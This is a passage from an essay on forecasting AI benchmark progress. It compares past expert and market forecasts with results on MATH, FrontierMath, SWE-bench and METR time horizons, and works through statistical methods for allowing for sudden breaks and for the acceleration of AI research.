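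The participants underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. A few dozen of them explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI concluded that some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Many had also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because evidence that a model could carry out cyberattacks would bring more scrutiny. The participants' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, though Epoch AI still considers their reasons broadly correct: software repair suited reasoning models, companies were working hard to improve their scores, and the benchmark appeared to be on the steep part of its S-curve. The participants overestimated how much these factors would raise the score.

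Other well-informed forecasters were also too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score that month was about 75%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025). One of the scenario's curves also implied that AI would complete four-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5 could complete only 25-minute tasks at that reliability.

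### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI researchers, economists, people in industry and policy specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results from the panel's 339 experts. The best score on FrontierMath was 19% at the time. The median expert expected it to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

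The experts' forecast soon looked too slow. By the end of 2025, the record had gone about two-fifths of the way from 19% to 75%, on either the percentage or the logit scale, in about an eighth of the forecast time. Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were much more optimistic. In July 2025, Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 57% chance that AI would reach 80% by the end of 2026.

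The final comparison may be difficult because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, the institute should test models on the original problems if it can. If many of the errors affected the official answers, even a perfect model would lose points on the original set. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the hardest problems, instead uses the updated set if it is about as difficult as the original, so forecasters need to know which version of a benchmark will decide the result.

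In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Doubling every seven months, METR's original rate for the 50% horizon, would produce almost exactly that figure, while the more recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months would produce about 7.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

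This time the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, with a median date of 2028 rather than 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. In the 2022 tournament they had been more cautious than the AI experts, so it would be a mistake to adjust every new superforecaster estimate upwards by the same amount.

Progress also soon outpaced specialists' extrapolation of a newer measure. A research team used data up to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models could complete without writing any chain of thought. Their median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the lower limit of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

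Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey for 2025, also underestimated progress the following year. In January 2026, she published ten predictions about tasks that AI might be able to do by December, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She reviewed them in mid-August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) and concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress exceeded her expectations most in mathematics. She had predicted that AI would probably solve the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, but several systems achieved perfect scores.

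Her probabilities may still turn out to be reasonable. If they are right, AI should achieve about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By her count, it had clearly or probably achieved three of the easier tasks by August, and at most one of the harder ones. Some tasks, such as organising a wedding, were still far out of reach.

### People compared with fitted trends

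Four of these forecasts can be set against a simple extrapolation:

| Benchmark and date | People's median | Fitted trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 85% | 69.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | Over 100% | 40.7% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 82% | 85% | 86.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |

The first and third rows use Steinhardt's forecasts, and the others use the AI Digest survey. The trend for MMLU is a straight line from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5%. The trend for SWE-bench Verified is Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026 with the best harnesses. The FrontierMath line runs through the scores just before and after o3, which were only weeks apart.

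Forecasters did much better than the trend line in the first two cases, when a break had just happened. Fitting a line across a jump assumes that the jump reflects the normal rate of progress, and the forecasters knew that benchmarks rarely keep rising so quickly. In the other two cases, where progress had been steadier, the line was slightly closer. On Cybench, some participants would probably have done better by relying more on the trend. The comparison supports using judgement to correct a trend after a break, but it includes no case of people predicting a large break in advance.

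### Why some forecasters did better

The superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament raised their forecasts after Minerva's result became widely known, so knowledge of recent results clearly made a difference there. But Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was too low even though the two scores that contradicted it were public. Its forecasters lacked either the time or the expertise to combine the scores.

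Steinhardt's own record suggests that effort also matters. His expectations for MATH in 2021 were far too low, but a year later, after an hour of structured work, his forecasts were among the best. Selection can't explain an improvement in one person's forecasts, though knowing Minerva's result and having an easier year to predict may also have helped him. He suspects that the experts he spoke to in 2021 did badly partly because they answered casually in conversation.

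Hypermind paid its forecasters for accuracy, but Steinhardt still ranked them last. One participant thought the Hypermind forecasters were less well informed than others. He also suspected that their estimates stayed too close to the current score because the forecasting page displayed it.

Selection effects are harder to rule out when comparing groups. Experts who publish forecasts may be more confident or better informed than their colleagues. AI Digest recruited survey participants mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but that half predicted the 2025 results no better than the rest. Working in AI may also matter less than expected. *Introducing LEAP* compares the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and finds significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons,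 not much more than chance would produce.

Discussion with other forecasters doesn't always help either. According to a reader's comment on Cotra and Piper's post, the AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament at first forecast a much higher cost for the largest training run in 2030 than the superforecasters did. The experts lowered their forecasts after the discussion, and both groups ended at about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra and Piper expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025.

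Some of the best-informed people don't publish forecasts. In a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the same former Hypermind participant said he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another commenter replied that prediction markets should welcome inside information because it makes their forecasts more accurate. A third objected that using it would betray the company that had shared it in confidence. If insiders keep such results confidential, a public forecast can be far too low even when someone already knows the answer.

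## Making forecasts that allow for breaks

In the comparisons above, forecasters mostly corrected a trend after a break had happened. They could also keep the fitted trend and add an explicit probability of a break before the forecast date. This requires estimating how often breaks occur and how large they are.

If breaks arrive at random at an average rate of h a year, the chance of at least one within t years is

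P(break) = 1 − e^(−ht)

Steinhardt used the same formula for the arrival of new papers. The forecast then becomes a mixture of two cases:

- with probability e^(−ht), logit(score) = trend + noise
- with probability 1 − e^(−ht), logit(score) = trend + noise + J

J is the size of the jump, drawn from a distribution that the forecaster states in advance.

### A worked example

On a hypothetical benchmark, the record score is 20%, or a logit of −1.39. The fitted line rises by 0.69 logits a year, so it reaches a logit of 0, or 50%, in two years. The forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 logits.

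Suppose that a break comes once every five years on average (h = 0.2), and that jumps follow a normal distribution with an average of 1.5 logits and a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance of a break within two years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If one comes, the final logit averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.7²), or 0.81. The 95th percentile of the mixture is the value x that solves

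0.67 Φ(x / 0.4) + 0.33 Φ((x − 1.5) / 0.81) = 0.95

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The solution is x = 2.33, a score of 91%. Other values of h give:

| Breaks a year (h) | Chance of a break in two years | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain trend) | 0% | 50% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 51% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 56% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 70% | 93% |

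Even rare breaks raise the 95th percentile a lot but hardly affect the median. Once breaks are fairly common, a higher rate mostly moves the median, and the 95th percentile depends more on the size of the jumps. The break term matters little for very short forecasts, because at h = 0.2 the chance of a break takes about three months to reach 5%.

This version allows only one jump, but the chance of two or more breaks in two years is about 6%. Drawing a separate jump for each break raises the 95th percentile from 91% to 94%.

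### How often breaks happen

The broadest data on sudden progress come from AI Impacts, a research group that studied 37 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly represented more than a century of progress at the old rate. Such jumps occurred in 32% of the trends.

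These results give very different values of h depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Large jumps occurred about 0.001 times a year in the average trend, but they made up 1.4% of new data points. Epoch AI's index gets about four new records a year, so the rate per data point implies an h of about 0.06, roughly 60 times the 0.001 from counting per year. The rate per data point is probably the better guide, because many of the historical trends went decades or centuries without a new record.

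AI Impacts chose many of its trends because people suspected they contained jumps. Grace therefore treats the 32% as at most an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. But the threshold of a century is far too high for benchmarks. In the example above, even ten years of progress would take the score from 20% to 99.6%, so a count of much smaller jumps would be more useful.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extrapolate the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing more like a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

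A forecaster can raise h if there is a specific reason to expect a break. The first intercontinental missiles cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft but could not cover the distance. A rocket with enough range must travel very fast, so Grace thinks someone following the trend in rocket speed could have predicted the jump. For benchmarks, a comparable sign would be a technique that is improving quickly on easier tasks but cannot yet solve the harder ones.

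Early gains on new benchmarks are more relevant, but they are also a biased sample. Evans picked LAMBADA as an example after Minerva's result, and scores on it rose by 2.5 logits in the first year, nearly as much as scores on MATH rose to reach Minerva's record. An unbiased estimate would need the first-year gains on every benchmark released in some period, including those that researchers soon abandoned. It would apply mainly to new benchmarks, where the first serious attempt often brings a large gain.

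The 2021 forecasting contest avoids part of this problem because Steinhardt's group chose its four benchmarks before anyone knew the results. There was one very large jump in six benchmark-years (all four benchmarks in the first year, and MATH and MMLU in the second), which gives an h of about 0.17. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.004 to 0.9. Counting the smaller surprise on MMLU in 2022 as a break would double the estimate. The group had also picked benchmarks on which models still had much room to improve.

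### How large the jumps are

The cases in earlier sections can help forecasters estimate the size of a jump. The table compares each result with what a forecaster would have expected, based on the contest forecast for MATH in 2022 and fitted trends for the others.

| Break | Expected | Result | Jump in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva on MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 |
| MATH with code, 2023 | 72% | 84.3% | 0.7 |
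| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, by the contest trend | 57% | 75.7% | 0.9 |
| o3, by the trend in reasoning models | 35% | 75.7% | 1.8 |
| o3, by the trend in GPT models | 6% | 75.7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 49% | 62.7% | 0.6 |

The average jump of 1.5 logits in the worked example is within this range. However, these cases are in the table because they attracted attention as breaks, so they probably overstate the typical size of a jump. They also can't show how often breaks occur, because nobody has counted the benchmarks on which nothing unusual happened. A forecaster who uses the large jump for o3 also has to use the GPT trend as the baseline, because adding 3.9 logits to the contest trend would count much of the same progress twice.

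A break may also change the rate of progress afterwards. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had a sharp change of rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds generally, a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. There are clear exceptions, such as the Egyptian pyramids, after which nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years. Steinhardt also expected benchmark progress to slow after a large early jump. Each break drawn in a forecast should therefore include a change of slope, which may be up or down.

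### Updating a forecast after a break

After a jump, economists have several ways to keep the old trend from distorting later forecasts. Intercept correction, which Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied, adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. A shorter estimation window drops the oldest data. Averaging over windows fits the model to several periods of different lengths and takes the mean of the forecasts, so the forecaster doesn't have to know exactly when the break occurred.

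The invented benchmark in the opening section rose by 4.8 points a year and then jumped by 12 points in year six. If the jump is permanent and the old rate continues, the score in year seven will be 61.2. The methods give these forecasts:

| Method | Forecast for year seven |
|---|---|
| Old line, uncorrected | 49.2 |
| Line refitted to all six scores | 57.2 |
| Line through the last four scores | 61.4 |
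| Line through the last two scores | 73.8 |
| Average of the three refitted lines | 64.1 |
| Old line with intercept correction | 61.2 |

The line through two scores does worst because it repeats the whole jump every year. Intercept correction is exactly right here only because the jump was permanent and the new score contained no noise. If the score in year six had been a fluke, the corrected forecast would be 12 points too high.

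The latest miss equals the jump plus one score's noise, which has standard deviation σ. Adding the miss to the next forecast removes the bias but doubles the noise variance from σ² to 2σ², so it reduces the average squared error only if the jump is larger than σ. Averaging the last k misses lowers that threshold to σ/√k but requires waiting for k scores after the break.

Dropping old data has a similar drawback. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a series whose average changes from μ₁ to μ₂ after 250 of 500 observations. An estimate from all 500 is about halfway between the two averages, with a squared bias of (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4. Using only the last 250 removes the bias but raises the variance from σ²/500 to σ²/250. The paper's method keeps the longer window unless the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold.

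By this calculation, the old data are worth keeping only if the average moved by less than about 0.09σ. With five observations on each side of the break, the limit rises to 0.63σ, so it makes sense to accept more bias when the series is short. Dropping the first five of ten evenly spaced scores doubles the variance of an estimated average, but makes the variance of an estimated slope about eight times as large.

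*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the best forecast can include data from before the break. How far back the data should go depends on what changed and in which direction, according to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, also by Pesaran and Timmermann, proposes choosing the starting point with a reversed cumulative-sum test, which works backwards from the newest data to find where the series stops behaving the same way.

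Corrections based on past errors can be least reliable just after a break, when a forecaster most needs them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tested a correction to the average of several forecasts on simulated series in which the persistence of shocks changed halfway through. In every scenario, the correction did worse in the first 12 periods after the change than it did later. If each new record on Epoch AI's index counts as one period, 12 periods take nearly three years.

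### The case for keeping the plain trend

A long trend may already include the effects of past breakthroughs. If breaks came at rate h with an average size of μ, the fitted slope b is roughly

b = s + hμ

where s is the rate of progress between breaks. Adding a break term to b counts the breakthroughs twice. In the worked example, hμ is 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.3 logits a year. If the fitted slope of 0.69 already contains that, ordinary progress is only 0.39 logits a year. The mixture then has a median of 41%, below the plain forecast of 50%, and a 95th percentile of 85%, which is still far above the plain forecast's 66%.

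This argument is therefore a better reason to keep the trend as the central forecast than to keep the narrow interval. It also holds only if the series is long enough to have included several breaks. The MATH record was too short in 2021, and Epoch AI's index was closer to long enough by September 2024.

The historical trends give the plain forecast some support. In the average trend AI Impacts studied, large jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress, even though the group had looked for trends with jumps. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that made deep learning popular, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition.

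Expecting a particular break can also make a forecast worse. A large jump in METR's time horizon seemed plausible for 2025 but did not happen, and ryan_greenblatt put that year's progress at perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. A forecast that added a large jump to the trend would have been less accurate than one that modestly steepened it.

### Why wider upper tails may still be worth it

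Allowing for breaks lowers a forecast's score slightly if none comes and raises it much more if one does. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual result. In the worked example at h = 0.2, the mixture scores about 0.36 less than the plain trend if the result is 50%, and about 5.2 more if a typical jump brings the result to 82%. The mixture is therefore the better choice if the true chance of such a break within two years is above roughly 6%, or about one break in 30 years of benchmark history. This can hold even if the estimate of h is much too high.

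Detailed models of AI progress can also assign too little probability to very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their group's model. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. These forecasts may have been less wrong than they look, because the true speed-up is very uncertain.

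Forecasters don't yet have enough experience to know how wide the tails should be. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check whether stated probabilities are right. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, both to detect discontinuities and to extend trends.

### Breaks that slow progress down

Since records can't fall, a downward break in a state-of-the-art series usually appears as a lower slope. If the slope in the worked example halves immediately, the forecast for two years ahead drops from 50% to 33%. Giving this slowdown a 10% chance lowers the 5th percentile from 34% to 30%. A 10% chance of an upward jump raises the 95th percentile by much more, from 66% to 81%.

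Progress could slow if an important input, such as training computation, stopped growing. The slowdown might be larger than a forecaster would expect from that input alone, because some algorithms help more as computation increases. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new network design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run, but 4 times as efficient in one with 100,000 times as much computation. If computation stopped growing, so would the design's benefit, and a forecaster who had attributed the whole gain to better algorithms would expect too much progress. Davidson thinks this error is probably small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, because computation changes less in that time.

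The mixture can include this risk as a separate event with its own probability. That probability should be based on evidence about the input, such as plans for new data centres or limits on the supply of chips, because scores from a period of steady growth don't show what happens when that growth ends.

### Extrapolating the acceleration itself

Some forecasters go further and assume that progress will keep speeding up. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She starts from a doubling of overall progress at Anthropic and infers the speedup that AI must be giving the researchers.

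In this calculation, capability depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. AI research assistants improve only the algorithms. If the two inputs had contributed equally to past progress, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, a factor of 2.5 would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

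Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

With the same computation, progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required rises over time. Cotra's estimate for the present is a factor of about 10, which she calls very uncertain. It is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

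The prediction of superintelligence within a year also assumes that better AI will keep speeding up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the key question is whether this feedback would accelerate progress even with computation held fixed. He sees the METR assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

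*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes the compounding case as a speed-up of 2 times, then 4, then 8. If each stage lasted a year, the three years would bring as much progress as 14 years at the old rate. A speed-up that stayed at 2 would bring 6 years' worth. The two cases are identical in the first year, so they are hard to tell apart early on. The public data also fit other explanations, including dprkay's combination of a jump and a moderately steeper slope.

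Near-term dates depend less on this assumption than one might expect. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones. Extending the recent rate without further acceleration gives July or September 2027. Their full model, which includes automation's effects, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures with a speed-up of at least about 1.7 in November 2026. Part of the difference comes from a higher estimate of current AI abilities. The date moves later if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

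Errors grow quickly when a forecaster extrapolates the acceleration. METR estimates that the current pace is about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If the pace rises by the same factor again next year, that range becomes 1.7 to 9 times the old rate. A forecaster can still include continued acceleration in the mixture as a case with its own probability, and keep the fitted trend for the other cases.
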